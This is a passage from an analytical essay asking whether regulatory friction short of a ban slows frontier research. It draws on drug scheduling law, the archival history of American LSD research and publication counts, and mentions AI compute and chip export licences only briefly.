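# Does regulation short of a ban slow frontier research? The evidence from drug scheduling and what it implies for AI

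## What regulatory friction is and what counts as slowing research

Regulatory friction is the cost, delay, uncertainty or scarcity that legal requirements add to research without forbidding it. A chemist who needs a licence to keep a drug in the laboratory, or who has to wait for an inspection before starting, faces friction. Under prohibition, either the law rules the research out or officials routinely refuse permission. The United States has required special permits for research on drugs such as LSD and cannabis for more than half a century. Since 2022 it has also required export licences for advanced AI chips. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The friction from these policies may reduce frontier research, which aims at results or capabilities nobody has yet reached, or may only move or postpone it.

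Regulatory friction is closely related to what scholars of public administration call administrative burden. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, in *Administrative burden*, identify three burdens that citizens bear when they deal with the state: learning the rules, complying with them, and the psychological strain of both. They argue that the size of the burden often reflects a deliberate political choice. A permit process may therefore be slow because its designers intended it to be, so evidence that a rule slows research does not show that the rule has failed.

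### Drug schedules, treaties and training runs

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. *Asymmetry in Psychoactive Research* (Lebrero-Tatay, Sebag and Ezquerra-Romano, 2022) gives heroin, LSD, psilocybin and MDMA as examples. Schedule II drugs, such as cocaine and methadone, also carry a high risk of abuse but have some medical use. Schedules III to V cover drugs with progressively lower risk, such as ketamine (III), benzodiazepines (IV) and codeine mixtures (V).

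Anyone who handles these drugs, other than the patient, needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Registration comes with requirements for records, secure storage, inspections and, for Schedules I and II, annual production quotas (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)*). Doctors can prescribe a Schedule II drug, but a Schedule I drug is legal only in a federally approved study. To test one in people, researchers must also file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as they must for any unapproved drug. Cannabis is currently in two schedules. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved and state-licensed medical products to Schedule III and opened a hearing on the rest. By early November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's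 decision (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

Two United Nations treaties underlie the national laws. Article 4 of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, adopted in 1961, obliges governments to limit drugs such as opium, coca and cannabis to medical and scientific purposes. The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* extends control to hallucinogens, stimulants and depressants, and 184 states have joined it, according to the United Nations' *Convention on psychotropic substances* (1971) record. Schedule I is the strictest list in the 1971 treaty and in American law, but the strictest list in the 1961 treaty is Schedule IV.

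Neither treaty forbids research. The drafters of the 1961 treaty considered an absolute ban on a few substances. *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, Boister's introductory note for the UN, describes how the conference dropped the idea because delegates saw scientific and medical uses for the drugs. The preamble of the 1971 treaty states that availability for medicine and science "should not be unduly restricted". Its article 7 then deliberately adds friction for Schedule I drugs by requiring a special licence, close supervision, limits on the quantity supplied, detailed records, and authorisation from both governments for every international shipment.

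Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is the input to AI development that regulators can most easily regulate. It comes mostly from specialised chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, which let the same compute produce a more capable model. This is called algorithmic progress. OpenAI's training run for GPT-4, the computation that produced the model from data, took 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by late 2025 the largest data centre could have done about 70 runs of that size in the same period.

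### The four forms of friction

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, recorded what British permits cost his own group. *Illegal Drugs Laws* (Nutt, 2015) argues for reform, and nobody has audited its figures, but it provides a compact set of examples that help distinguish the forms of friction.

Money is the most visible form of friction. Getting a British licence for the strictest schedule cost about £5,000, of which £3,000 was for the licence and £2,000 for police checks, stronger drug cabinets and the like. This is small compared with the budget of a clinical trial, but Nutt put the total cost of research on these drugs at about ten times that of comparable work on legal drugs. He gives no breakdown, but most of the difference must come from something other than the fee.

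Waiting time is one candidate. The licence took about a year, and clearing all the hurdles took several.

Even a researcher with money and a licence can have trouble getting a drug. Nutt knew of no company anywhere approved to make LSD to the manufacturing standard that European rules require for human trials. Only four of Britain's many hundreds of hospitals were licensed to hold drugs like it.

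Researchers can be uncertain both whether they will get approval and whether it will last. Nutt's group was developing legal compounds related to MDMA to treat involuntary movements in patients with Parkinson's disease. Shops began to sell similar compounds for recreation, and Parliament banned a broad chemical class that happened to include the group's compounds. The project stopped because some of its sites could not afford the licences.

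In practice, one form of friction can turn into another. A seemingly minor detail, such as how long a licence is valid, can cause a shortage. British import licences for controlled drugs were valid for eight weeks. The paperwork between university and supplier often took longer, so the licence expired and the group had to apply again. Nutt was on his third licence for *placebo* cannabis and still had not received any.

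### Where friction becomes prohibition

In his article, Nutt describes many drugs as "effectively banned from research", but he also reports that his group had become the first in Britain to study psilocybin and the first in fifty years to study LSD. It was possible to get permission, so the restrictions count as friction under the definitions used here, though the friction was severe.

Harder cases arise when a permit exists in law but almost nobody gets one. American churches can petition the DEA for a religious exemption to use a controlled drug. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the DEA had granted none as of January 2024 and that one petition had waited almost eight years. There had been 24 petitioners since fiscal year 2016. Marijuana Moment, a cannabis news site, later reported the first successful petition, from a church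 that uses the psychedelic brew ayahuasca. These petitions do not concern research, but they show that a legal route can exist for years without anyone completing it.

The same rules can ban one activity and only slow another, as they did with cannabis research. For over fifty years, the DEA registered only one farm to grow the plant for science, according to the Congressional Research Service; by March 2023 it had registered seven growers. In the decades with a single farm, the rules effectively banned everyone else from growing research cannabis. Scientists who wanted to study the plant faced friction instead, since the farm did supply them, though they complained about both quality and quantity.

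The share of applications that succeed and the time they take are better guides to how much a regulation slows research than the wording of the statute. Even the success rate can mislead, because a regulator that approves nine out of ten applications may have deterred ninety more from people who expected a refusal.

### When a project goes ahead

A simple rule connects the forms of friction to a researcher's choice. A project goes ahead if

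p · V · e^(−rd) > C + F

where p is the chance of approval, V the value of the result to whoever is deciding, r the yearly discount rate, d the delay in years, C the ordinary cost of the work and F the cost of compliance. The term e^(−rd) shrinks the value of a result that arrives late. Fees raise F, waiting raises d, and uncertainty lowers p. Scarcity has no letter of its own. It acts as a higher F if a rare supplier charges more, as a longer d if there is a queue, and as a p of zero if nobody makes the material.

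If a project is worth £1 million to its sponsor and ordinarily costs £400,000, a £5,000 licence won't change the decision to go ahead. At a discount rate of 5%, a three-year wait cuts the project's value to about £861,000, still twice the cost. If the chance of approval is also only one half, the expected value falls to £430,000, just above the £405,000 cost including the licence. A similar project worth £900,000 would have an expected value of £387,000, so the sponsor would drop it. If compliance multiplied the total cost by ten, as in Nutt's estimate, only a project worth more than about £9.3 million would go ahead with the same delay and odds.

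The result depends heavily on the discount rate, r. When r is 5%, a one-year wait reduces the value by less than a twentieth. A doctoral student with three years of funding, or a company whose rival may publish first, behaves as if r were far higher. At 30%, the same three-year wait removes about 60% of the value, and the £1 million project fails too.

The rule exaggerates the effect of a doubtful approval by assuming that the team spends the full ordinary cost, C, even if the regulator refuses. A team that can wait for the decision before spending C needs only p · e^(−rd) · (V − C) > F. The £1 million project then has an expected gain of about £258,000 before subtracting the £5,000 application cost, so applying is an easy choice. Uncertainty therefore deters most where teams have to hire staff or equip a laboratory before the regulator decides, or where the law may change after they have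 spent the money.

### Four things that can happen to the work

If enough projects fail the test and nothing replaces them, there is less research. People usually mean this when they say that regulation slows science, but it is only one possible outcome.

Regulation may displace research to another country, to a substitute subject, or out of the regulated institutions altogether. Nutt's account includes incentives for the first two. The United States and Switzerland accepted high-purity drugs in trials without the full manufacturing approval that Britain required. And when Britain put hundreds of chemical relatives of ketamine into its strictest schedule, ketamine itself stayed in a lower one and remained available to study. In either case, a count of British papers on the banned compounds would show a loss, but a worldwide count of papers on the underlying problem might show a much smaller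 one.

A delayed field may also catch up, meaning that it progresses faster after the restriction ends and recovers some or all of the delay. Catch-up is most plausible where researchers have kept their designs ready and the tools have improved in the meantime, and least plausible where the specialists have retired or changed fields.

The total amount of research may also hold steady while the mix of projects changes. The rule keeps projects with a high V *to the sponsor*, which can differ from their value to science or to patients. It favours institutions that already hold the licences and questions with predictable answers. Frontier work has an uncertain V and usually needs several rounds of permission, so a field can lose most of it while publishing as many papers as before.

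### One delay, or a delay at every step

The number of times researchers must seek permission matters more than the length of any one wait. If each research step takes three years and builds on the last, a field completes ten steps in thirty years. If each step also requires a one-year wait for permission, the field completes only seven in that time.

| | Time to complete step ten | Steps done after 30 years | Years behind at year 30 |
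|---|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 30 years | 10 | 0 |
| One year, once | 31 years | 9⅔ | 1 |
| One year at every step | 40 years | 7½ | 7½ |

With a wait at every step, the field takes 30 years to reach the point it would otherwise have reached in 22.5, and it falls further behind for as long as the rule lasts. If a step takes s years and the wait adds w years, the share of steps lost is w/(s + w), which is a quarter here. A wait that occurs only once delays the field by w years, however long the programme runs.

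This is why the same approval time can slow research a little or a lot. A one-year wait at the start of a thirty-year programme barely slows it. A one-year wait before every three-year step cuts progress by a quarter, and before every three-month step, roughly the length of GPT-4's training run, it would cut progress by four fifths. A single long wait can delay research less than a short one that recurs. A federal appeals court noted in 2019 that petitions to move a drug to another schedule had taken about nine years on average. Waiting nine years once delays a chain of research as much as waiting a year for a licence at each of nine successive steps.

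Whether a wait recurs often depends on the details of the rules. The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025, which tightened control of fentanyl's chemical relatives, also loosened the rules for much Schedule I research. *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that scientists who already hold a registration for Schedule I or II research can begin a new project within 30 days of notifying the DEA, if the project has an IND or funding from the federal health or veterans' departments. For scientists with such a project but no registration, the DEA must issue a decision, or a formal notice of proposed refusal, within 45 days. Adding another drug from the same schedule no longer requires a new inspection. If the DEA keeps to the deadline, a 30-day wait before each three-year step would add less than 3% to the time the steps take.

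The arithmetic assumes that each step has to wait for the one before and that nobody can apply early. If ten unrelated projects start together and each waits a year, the field is one year behind despite ten project-years of waiting. If teams in a dependent chain file the next application while the current experiment is running, and half the wait overlaps with useful work, each step takes three and a half years and the field completes about 8.6 steps. Pass-through is the share of an imposed delay that appears as delay in the field's results, which is one half in the overlapping case.

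A field can take a long time to catch up after a rule ends, even if research then speeds up. Suppose the rule ends in year 30, when the field has completed seven and a half steps, and each later step takes two and a half years instead of three. The field would need another 37.5 years to catch up with where it would have been without the rule. At two years a step, it would need 15.

### The comparison that would prove a slowdown

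"Where it would have been" refers to the counterfactual, the course the field would have taken without the rule, which nobody can observe. A fall in research after a law takes effect is weak evidence on its own that the law caused it, because lost funding, changing fashions and disappointing results also end research programmes. All three are possible causes of the decline of American LSD research.

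A better test compares the regulated field with a similar one that the rule did not affect. Suppose papers on a newly controlled drug fall from 100 a year to 60, while papers on a comparable uncontrolled drug fall from 100 to 80. Of the 40-paper drop, 20 probably would have happened anyway, which leaves 20 to attribute to the law. This works only if the two fields would otherwise have followed the same trend, and good matches are hard to find. Lebrero-Tatay and colleagues gathered 956,703 publications on 15 drugs from 1960 to 2018 and compared legal with controlled substances. But the legal group includes alcohol and caffeine, which researchers would study heavily under any drug law.

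Displacement can distort the comparison even when the two drugs are well matched. Suppose ten of those 80 papers came from scientists who left the controlled drug because of the new law. Without the law, the uncontrolled drug would have had 70 papers, and the controlled drug, following the same trend, would also have had 70. The controlled drug therefore lost ten papers, not 20, and the two fields together lost none.

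The HALT Fentanyl Act has accidentally created conditions close to those needed to test this. Its faster route has a known starting date and is open to only some Schedule I projects, so one could compare eligible and ineligible projects before and after July 2025. The comparison would have to count results as well as registrations, because a faster licence may only shift the delay to the drug supplier or the ethics board. Researchers may also seek federal money or an IND to qualify, which would enlarge the eligible group without adding any research. Because steps in this research can take three years, most of the results that could settle the question do not exist yet.

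## The archives on American LSD research, 1962 to 1976

American psychiatrists began to study LSD in 1949 and had stopped by the late 1970s, so historians can follow the field from beginning to end. In *Prohibited or regulated?*, the historian Matthew Oram (2016) used memos and letters in the FDA's files to check the usual account of why the research stopped. He found that no law of the period forbade the research, and that it fell most steeply when a drug company changed its plans. In the usual account, young people took to the drug, Congress banned it, and the research stopped. Ulrich and Patten, for example, wrote in *Rise, Decline, and Fall of LSD* that research "virtually ceased" once the government had banned LSD.

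Most of this work used LSD to assist psychotherapy. In psycholytic therapy, patients took low or medium doses over many sessions to bring up memories and weaken their defences. Psychedelic therapy, which therapists tried mainly on alcoholics, built up to a single high dose and an experience that they hoped would change the patient's outlook. The main dates and counts in Oram's account are these:

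| Date | What changed | Position of LSD researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | New rules for testing any unapproved drug in people | Sandoz, the manufacturer, sponsors 17 investigators |
| February 1966 | First federal law aimed at LSD takes effect | About 70 investigators, with no direct change to their permission |
| April 1966 | Sandoz withdraws | 12 investigators continue; a Senate hearing in May speaks of nine programmes |
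| October 1970 | Congress puts LSD in Schedule I | Researchers need a further registration |
| 1974 | Federal mental health funding ends | Little research remains |
| 1976 | Research stops | None |

### The 1962 law and its single sponsor

Until 1963 a manufacturer could send an unapproved drug to any qualified researcher who signed a statement about facilities and supervision. Some firms distributed drugs in the name of research to build a market before approval. An estimated 16,000 patients received the sedative thalidomide in this way before doctors learned that it caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in October 1962 with the Drug Amendments, which gave the FDA oversight of tests in people and required proof that a drug worked before the agency could approve it for sale.

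The FDA's detailed rules took effect in February 1963 and created the IND, which required a study's sponsor to submit data on the drug's chemistry, manufacture and animal tests, along with the investigators' qualifications and a research plan. Sponsors of drugs already in human trials had until 7 June to file. The difficulty lay in supplying this information, because at that time a sponsor could start work on the day it filed. The FDA could stop the study later if the data were inadequate.

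Sandoz filed INDs for LSD and psilocybin shortly before the deadline. It agreed to supply only researchers who worked in hospitals and had grants or authority from the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a state agency or the Veterans Administration. Oram could not establish why. FDA officials said the restriction came out of talks between Sandoz and the NIMH and was unrelated to the new rules. Sandoz may also have been reacting to events at Harvard, which had just dismissed the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert over their informal use of psychedelics.

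The FDA's pharmacologists thought Sandoz's toxicity data were too thin and recommended that the agency consider ending the trials. The FDA's Bureau of Medicine disagreed, citing more than a thousand published papers that, in its view, recorded no deaths or serious side effects. Sandoz began with 17 investigators and had about 70 by 1966.

The fourfold rise suggests that the 1962 law did not quickly shut the field down. But the initial count of 17 dates from after Sandoz had stopped supplying private practitioners and everyone else who did not meet its criteria, so it leaves out any research that ended as a result.

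### How confidential data shut out other researchers

Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist, had worked with LSD since 1951 and still had a stock of it from Sandoz. He did not meet the company's new criteria, so he decided to sponsor his own research, and the FDA told him to submit an IND. In November 1963 he showed a draft to two officials, including Frances Kelsey, who had held up the approval of thalidomide. They told him the draft lacked chemical data and he should ask Sandoz for it.

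Sandoz refused, saying it would remain "the sole sponsor of LSD-25 in the United States". Abramson asked whether he could rely on the data the company had already given the FDA. Sandoz answered that the data were confidential, and the FDA would not consult them for another applicant without the company's written consent. The agency therefore had to judge Abramson's application as if it did not know how Sandoz made LSD, although Sandoz had made his stock and the agency had the description on file.

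In June 1964 the FDA sent an inspector to check that Abramson was not giving the drug to people. The inspector found no sign that he was, and assured him that nobody doubted his qualifications and that the delay "was just a matter of law". In July 1965, some 20 months after Abramson had shown officials his draft, the FDA terminated his IND. He continued animal studies but never resumed clinical work with LSD.

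Abramson had the drug and the experience, and with enough money he could in theory have repeated the animal tests. But only Sandoz, the manufacturer, could describe how the drug was made, so he had no chance of approval as long as Sandoz said no. Two ordinary rules together gave Sandoz this veto over everyone else's applications. One required every sponsor to supply manufacturing data, and the other kept such data secret. The system was open to all on paper, but for researchers outside Sandoz's list it was close to a ban. A dominant maker of AI chips might gain a similar veto under rules of this kind.

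The International Foundation for Advanced Study, in Menlo Park, California, met the same obstacle, but its case is less clear-cut. Myron Stolaroff, an electrical engineer, founded it in 1961, and it gave psychedelics to about 350 people. Sandoz left it out, probably because it treated outpatients. The Foundation filed its own IND on 5 June 1963 and referred to Sandoz's animal data without permission to use them. An FDA reviewer recommended termination that October. Kelsey held off for more than a year because the agency respected the Foundation's medical director, the psychiatrist Charles Savage, and wanted to give the group time to find the data, but the group never found them.

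Savage then accepted a post at Spring Grove State Hospital in Maryland, and in February 1965 the FDA terminated the Foundation's IND. Its letter to the group had also objected that the three co-investigators, all engineers, were unqualified. Their new principal investigator proposed to supervise the Californian project from New Jersey. Oram concludes that without a medically qualified leader the Foundation would have lost permission to test any drug, not just LSD. The case is therefore weaker evidence than Abramson's of the effect of confidential data alone.

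After the Foundation closed, Savage resumed his research at Spring Grove that same month. The new rules had moved him from a loosely run private clinic into a state hospital, whereas displacement usually suggests work that escapes regulation.

Oram argues that the FDA simply applied its new criteria to everyone, but his own evidence gives some reason to doubt that it applied them evenly. The agency excused Sandoz's inadequate toxicity data because the published literature was reassuring. Abramson and the Foundation could have pointed to the same literature, yet the FDA counted their lack of preclinical data against them. Since they had no manufacturing data either, equal treatment on toxicity would probably not have changed the outcome for them.

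### Sandoz withdraws

Congress first legislated specifically against LSD in July 1965, with the Drug Abuse Control Amendments, which banned manufacture, sale and distribution outside legitimate commerce and research. The amendments left possession for personal use legal, which Congress changed in 1968. None of their provisions directly affected researchers with an IND.

By late 1965 the FDA and the NIMH knew that Sandoz, whose patent on LSD had expired, planned to give up the drug. The NIMH was funding about 20 LSD projects, and in December its head of drug research, Jonathan Cole, called a meeting with Sandoz and the FDA to keep the supply going. Cole saw "some evidence of benefit" in alcoholism and in neuroses that had resisted other treatment. One option was for the FDA to approve LSD for sale under very restrictive labelling, but Sandoz did not intend to apply. The meeting ended with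 a tentative idea that the NIMH might cover the costs if Sandoz or somebody else acted as sponsor.

On 8 April 1966, two months after the new law took effect, Sandoz told the FDA that it would withdraw immediately. Its American medical director blamed growing misuse, publicity and black-market production.

Bad publicity could explain both why Sandoz gave up psilocybin at the same time as LSD and why it stopped distribution worldwide. The expired LSD patent cannot fully explain the decision, because Sandoz had isolated psilocybin only in the late 1950s. Nor can the American law fully explain a worldwide withdrawal. The new law may have added to the bad publicity, but Oram reports that the company's medical director cited misuse and the black market.

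On 11 April Sandoz recalled its LSD from most of the roughly 70 investigators. The FDA, the NIMH and the Veterans Administration had negotiated an exception for 12 who used the drug daily, allowing them to continue while they wrote their own INDs. Sandoz gave its remaining stock to the NIMH, which became the distributor. At a Senate hearing in May, Robert Kennedy questioned the FDA about a drop from 70 research programmes to nine. The figures of 12 and nine may differ because the first is for investigators and the second for programmes. By either count, the number fell by more than four fifths within weeks.

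The FDA's commissioner, James Goddard, agreed with Kennedy that all the programmes had been worthwhile. He said that some had been about to finish and that the other researchers were free to submit their own INDs. In *The trials of psychedelic medicine*, Oram concludes that the government did not deliberately hamper LSD research and worked to keep it going. The rescue supports that conclusion, but it was small and left nearly 60 investigators to start again or stop. Oram does not say how many reapplied.

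The 1962 law also contributed to the decline in 1966, even though Sandoz itself chose to withdraw. Before 1963, a doctor with a stock of LSD could have continued working after the manufacturer lost interest. Under the new rules, nobody could work without a sponsor. Sandoz had made sure that it was the only one, so when it withdrew, about 70 permissions lapsed at once.

### Four trials and a disputed test

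The 1962 law also required sponsors seeking approval for sale to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked. Officials preferred double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor researchers know who has received the drug. Oram (2012), in *Efficacy and Enlightenment*, argues that this standard suited LSD badly. Patients could tell they had received LSD as soon as it took effect, and therapists believed it helped only if they prepared the patient carefully and guided the session.

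Oram examined four trials that the NIMH funded between 1963 and 1968, all inspired by reports that psychedelic therapy cured alcoholics. Leo Hollister's team in Palo Alto gave 72 alcoholics either LSD or a stimulant, with no psychotherapy, and found no benefit from LSD. Keith Ditman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, also left out psychotherapy and compared LSD with a stimulant and a tranquilliser. It measured how therapeutic the session felt instead of how much patients drank afterwards, and found that LSD did no better than the other drugs.

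In the most elaborate trial, at Mendota State Hospital in Wisconsin, Arnold Ludwig and colleagues randomly assigned 176 men to one of four treatments: LSD with psychotherapy, LSD with psychotherapy and hypnosis, LSD alone, or solitary reflection. Social workers who did not know which treatment each man had received followed the men for a year. All four groups improved, and the LSD groups did no better than the solitary reflection group.

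At Spring Grove, Albert Kurland's team, which now included Savage, gave 117 patients the full psychedelic therapy with about 20 hours of preparation. One group took 450 micrograms of LSD and the other took 50, enough to produce some symptoms but not the intense experience the therapists wanted. After six months the team rated 53% of the high-dose group and 33% of the low-dose group as "essentially rehabilitated" in their drinking. After 18 months the figures were 54% and 47%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

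Oram faults the first three teams for concentrating on the design of the trial and neglecting the treatment. Savage made the same objection to the Wisconsin study at the time, calling it "bias in, bias out". The American Psychiatric Association gave that study an award for its methods. If Oram is right, the efficacy rule changed what LSD researchers studied, a drawback that counting trials would not reveal.

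This argument is not enough to defend the therapy, however, because Spring Grove did provide the full treatment, and the treatment's advantage still shrank from 20 percentage points to seven. By chance, the high-dose group also had an edge in marital status, schooling and previous admissions for alcoholism, although the team doubted that this explained the result.

It is also unclear how much the law contributed to the switch to controlled trials. Oram found no clear evidence that the FDA directly pressed LSD researchers to run them, and a senior official said in 1964 that the double-blind trial was not the only acceptable kind. Leading pharmacologists had already endorsed the method at a conference in 1956. LSD would probably have faced a controlled trial eventually under the old law too, but it might have been on sale by then. Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic, was approved in 1954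 on the basis of uncontrolled studies, and a well-controlled trial did not confirm its effect until 1960.

### Schedule I and the last grants

Hollister, Ditman and Ludwig had all published disappointing results by the time Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in October 1970. The Act placed LSD in Schedule I and required researchers to register with the Attorney General in addition to filing an IND. The health secretary judged the researcher and the project. If the secretary approved, the Attorney General could refuse only an applicant who had falsified the application, been convicted of a drug felony or lost the right to practise medicine.

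*Lost Souls Delivered* (Turner, 2024) states that in 1970 the government outlawed LSD for all uses, including medical research. The registration clause contradicts this, and the NIMH kept funding psychedelic research until 1974.

Sandoz's lack of commercial interest in LSD in the mid-1960s also helped put the drug in Schedule I, and so helped determine how much paperwork researchers faced in the 1970s. The criteria for Schedule I included no accepted medical use and no accepted safety. Oram shows from the congressional hearings that justice officials applied these criteria by checking whether the FDA had approved the drug for sale, not by making a scientific judgement. The FDA had not approved LSD, because Sandoz had never applied. The 1965 law that targeted LSD also targeted amphetamine, amid a similar outcry, but amphetamine had an established medical use and went into a less strict schedule.

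In 1974, the year it stopped funding LSD research, the NIMH reported that LSD had no therapeutic applications. Oram dates the end of the research to 1976. Hall, in *The 21st Century Revival of Therapeutic Research on Classic Psychedelic Drugs*, gives 1979, when Maryland stopped paying for psychedelic trials at Spring Grove. Hall gives several reasons for that decision. A congressional inquiry into Army and CIA experiments had caused public concern, and a conflict within the research group had led to an external review, which recommended spending the money on schizophrenia. Hall does not list scheduling or registration among the reasons. By either date, some research had continued for at least five years after LSD was placed in Schedule I.

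### Which rules were to blame?

The older explanation attributes the decline in LSD research mostly to drug control. Oram quotes the historian Steven Novak as writing that in 1966 "Congress cut off nearly all LSD research". The date is right, but Sandoz cut off the research, and the best-known intervention from Congress that spring was Kennedy's complaint that too little of it was continuing. Novak also argued that the crackdown began before the scandal over recreational use, in response to careless researchers in Southern California. This argument better fits the FDA's treatment of the Foundation, though the rules the FDA applied came from the thalidomide affair.

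Oram counts the dissertation *Regulation of the Medical Use of Psychedelics and Marijuana* (Doblin, 2001) among the works that blame the controls. It credits an FDA unit that existed from 1989 to 1995 with the policy of judging psychedelic studies by the same standards as all others, so psychedelic proposals had presumably faced harsher treatment before then. David Nutt's complaints about British licences also date from long after the 1970s. *Human hallucinogenic drug research in the United States* (1991), by a scientist who got permission to give the psychedelic DMT to volunteers, describes "daunting regulatory hurdles" that had discouraged others from trying.

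All this evidence is more relevant to the field's slow revival than to its collapse. Even if drug control did little to cause the decline in 1966, it could still have delayed recovery for years afterwards.

Oram, Hall and Bonson offer a different explanation. Hall (2021), in *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, argues that tighter regulation of all drug research, disappointing controlled trials and the industry's lack of interest acted together. Bonson (2017), in *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)*, finds that many investigators of the 1960s fell short of the new scientific and legal standards and regards their studies as pilot work, but finds that Kurland largely met the standards.

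Each of these causes explains a different part of the chronology. The IND rules explain why independents such as Abramson dropped out after 1963, but they explain the decline in 1966 only when combined with Sandoz's departure. The trial results came out between 1969 and 1971, too late to cause that decline but early enough to influence the NIMH before 1974. Because the 1962 rules applied to every new drug, they cannot explain on their own why LSD failed where others succeeded. LSD was unusual because its only sponsor did not want to sell it and its effects made a blind trial almost impossible.

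Under this newer explanation, regulation still did harm, because the IND rules were regulation too. The two camps disagree mainly about which rules did the damage, and up to 1970 the dates favour those who blame the general ones. After 1970 both kinds of rule applied, so their effects are much harder to separate. Dyck (2005) names both the new trial standards and criminalisation as causes in *Psychedelic Psychiatry*, a study centred on Canadian research.

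Turner argues that scientists themselves pushed for tighter control of LSD. They stressed its dangers to keep it away from the public, hoping they could still use it in research, but they helped persuade politicians that it was too dangerous for public use or research.

### Red tape and the applications nobody made

The best-known evidence about the 1970s is a 1972 survey, which Oram reports. Among readers of the newsletter *Behavior Today* who were interested in psychedelics, 81% rated government red tape as a "large" obstacle to research. These readers had good reason to resent the rules, and the figure does not measure how many of them had a project ready. "Red tape" could also mean the IND, the new registration or both.

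FDA officials replied that they received few applications, which they attributed to disillusionment with the drugs. But rules that deter researchers also produce few applications. The officials had a better argument in marijuana, which scientists were studying widely under the same schedule even though only one registered farm supplied them. Schedule I did not stop research in a field with money and interest behind it, but it may have stopped research in a weaker one. An application form that barely troubles a researcher with a secure grant can deter one whose funders have just read the Wisconsin results.

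Archives are good evidence of decisions. Abramson's file shows who refused him, when, and on what stated ground, which is enough to reject the claim that the FDA blocked him out of hostility to LSD. Motives are harder to recover, as the unexplained hospital restriction of 1963 shows. Studies that nobody proposed are the hardest to trace. Doblin spoke with every known researcher who had applied in the previous 15 years to give psychedelics to people, but even that method misses anyone who never applied.

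Researchers also had reasons other than paperwork to avoid the field. Hall reports that senior scientists advised younger ones to avoid psychedelics to protect their reputations. Oram writes that the effect of the 1970 registration requirement is "not easy to determine", and FDA files are unlikely to settle the question without a comparison with uncontrolled drugs.

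## Publication counts for controlled and uncontrolled drugs

Studies that nobody proposes leave no record in an archive, but if there are enough of them, fewer papers should be published. Several groups have counted papers on controlled drugs in databases such as Web of Science and PubMed, a method called bibliometrics. Their counts show that human studies of psychedelics almost disappeared for about 25 years while laboratory work continued. It is much harder to tell from the counts how much of this decline was due to drug control.

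### Fifteen drugs since 1960

Lebrero-Tatay and colleagues made the largest count, sorting 956,703 publications by drug, legal status and country. Legal substances and depressants accounted for 60% to 80% of the papers throughout 1960–2018. The number of papers on legal drugs typically grew exponentially, while growth for illegal drugs was uneven and at times negative. In Volteface's *Does anyone?*, a co-author takes these results as evidence that a drug's legal status affects how much research it receives.

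The 60–80% share is weak evidence for this, because the series begins only a year before the 1961 treaty and ten years before the Controlled Substances Act. If legal drugs already dominated the literature in 1960, those laws did not create the imbalance. They could still have widened it, since a fall in the other drugs' share from 40% to 20% would fit the reported range. The uneven growth is better evidence, but illegal drugs account for a small share of the papers, so the count for each drug is small, and small counts fluctuate more from year to year regardless of the law.

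The co-author also points to cannabis. Research on it began to grow visibly in 1996, the year California legalised medical use, though cannabis stayed in Schedule I under federal law. Scientists had identified the brain receptor that cannabis acts on only a few years earlier, and that discovery would have drawn researchers to the subject under any law.

### Laboratory work continued while human studies stopped

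*Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* attributes decades of suppressed publication to prohibition. Solmi, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed yearly figures in *A century of research on psychedelics*. They found 31,867 papers in Web of Science up to March 2022 (their abstract gives 31,687, apparently by mistake). The search covered LSD, psilocybin, MDMA and similar drugs, along with ketamine and phencyclidine (PCP), two anaesthetics that also distort perception.

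Output reached 174 papers in 1971, the year after Congress put LSD in Schedule I, and was still 171 in 1974. It then fell to about 130 a year and stayed there until 1990. Taken at face value, this is a moderate fall of about a quarter.

The real loss was probably larger, because science as a whole was growing. If it grew by 4% a year, a field that kept pace from 1971 would have published about 350 papers in 1989, so 130 papers would be a shortfall of more than 60%. The total also includes ketamine and PCP, which were attracting new research in the 1970s, so the fall for LSD and related drugs was presumably steeper.

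Solmi and colleagues also grouped papers that later authors often cited together, which roughly shows what the field was studying. The groups from the 1960s are mostly about the side effects of LSD. Two later groups, with average dates of 1974 and 1986, are about how LSD acts on serotonin receptors, so pharmacologists kept studying LSD in the laboratory long after 1970. Clinical trials of LSD and psilocybin, however, stopped in the mid-1970s and resumed around 2000.

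*The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of how people feel in the days and weeks after taking a psychedelic, shows the same gap. It found seven eligible articles from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998, and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. The topic is narrow, but broader searches also show the gap. Only about 320 clinical articles on eight psychedelics, including MDMA, were published from 1965 to 2018, with a lull of almost 25 years.

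Laboratories and clinics both needed a DEA registration for Schedule I drugs, so registration alone cannot explain why laboratory work continued while trials stopped. A trial also needed an IND, a drug pure enough to give to patients, and funding. By the mid-1970s, federal funding had ended and controlled trials had produced disappointing results. Schedule I may still have burdened trials more than laboratories, for example by making hospitals reluctant to store the drugs.

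The most influential papers have since shifted from the laboratory to the clinic. *Trends in the Top-Cited Articles on Classic Psychedelics* (Carhart-Harris, Griffiths and Lawrence, 2021) examined 77 highly cited articles. Of the 37 from before 2010, 22 were basic or preclinical and 10 were clinical. Of the 40 from 2010 onwards, 3 were preclinical and 27 were clinical. The review compares this to the usual path of a new medicine, from mechanism to patient. But psychiatrists had treated thousands of patients with LSD in the 1950s and 1960s. A list of highly cited papers leaves out most of that early clinical work, so it makes the field's history look more orderly than it was.

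### Cannabis and LSD in the same schedule

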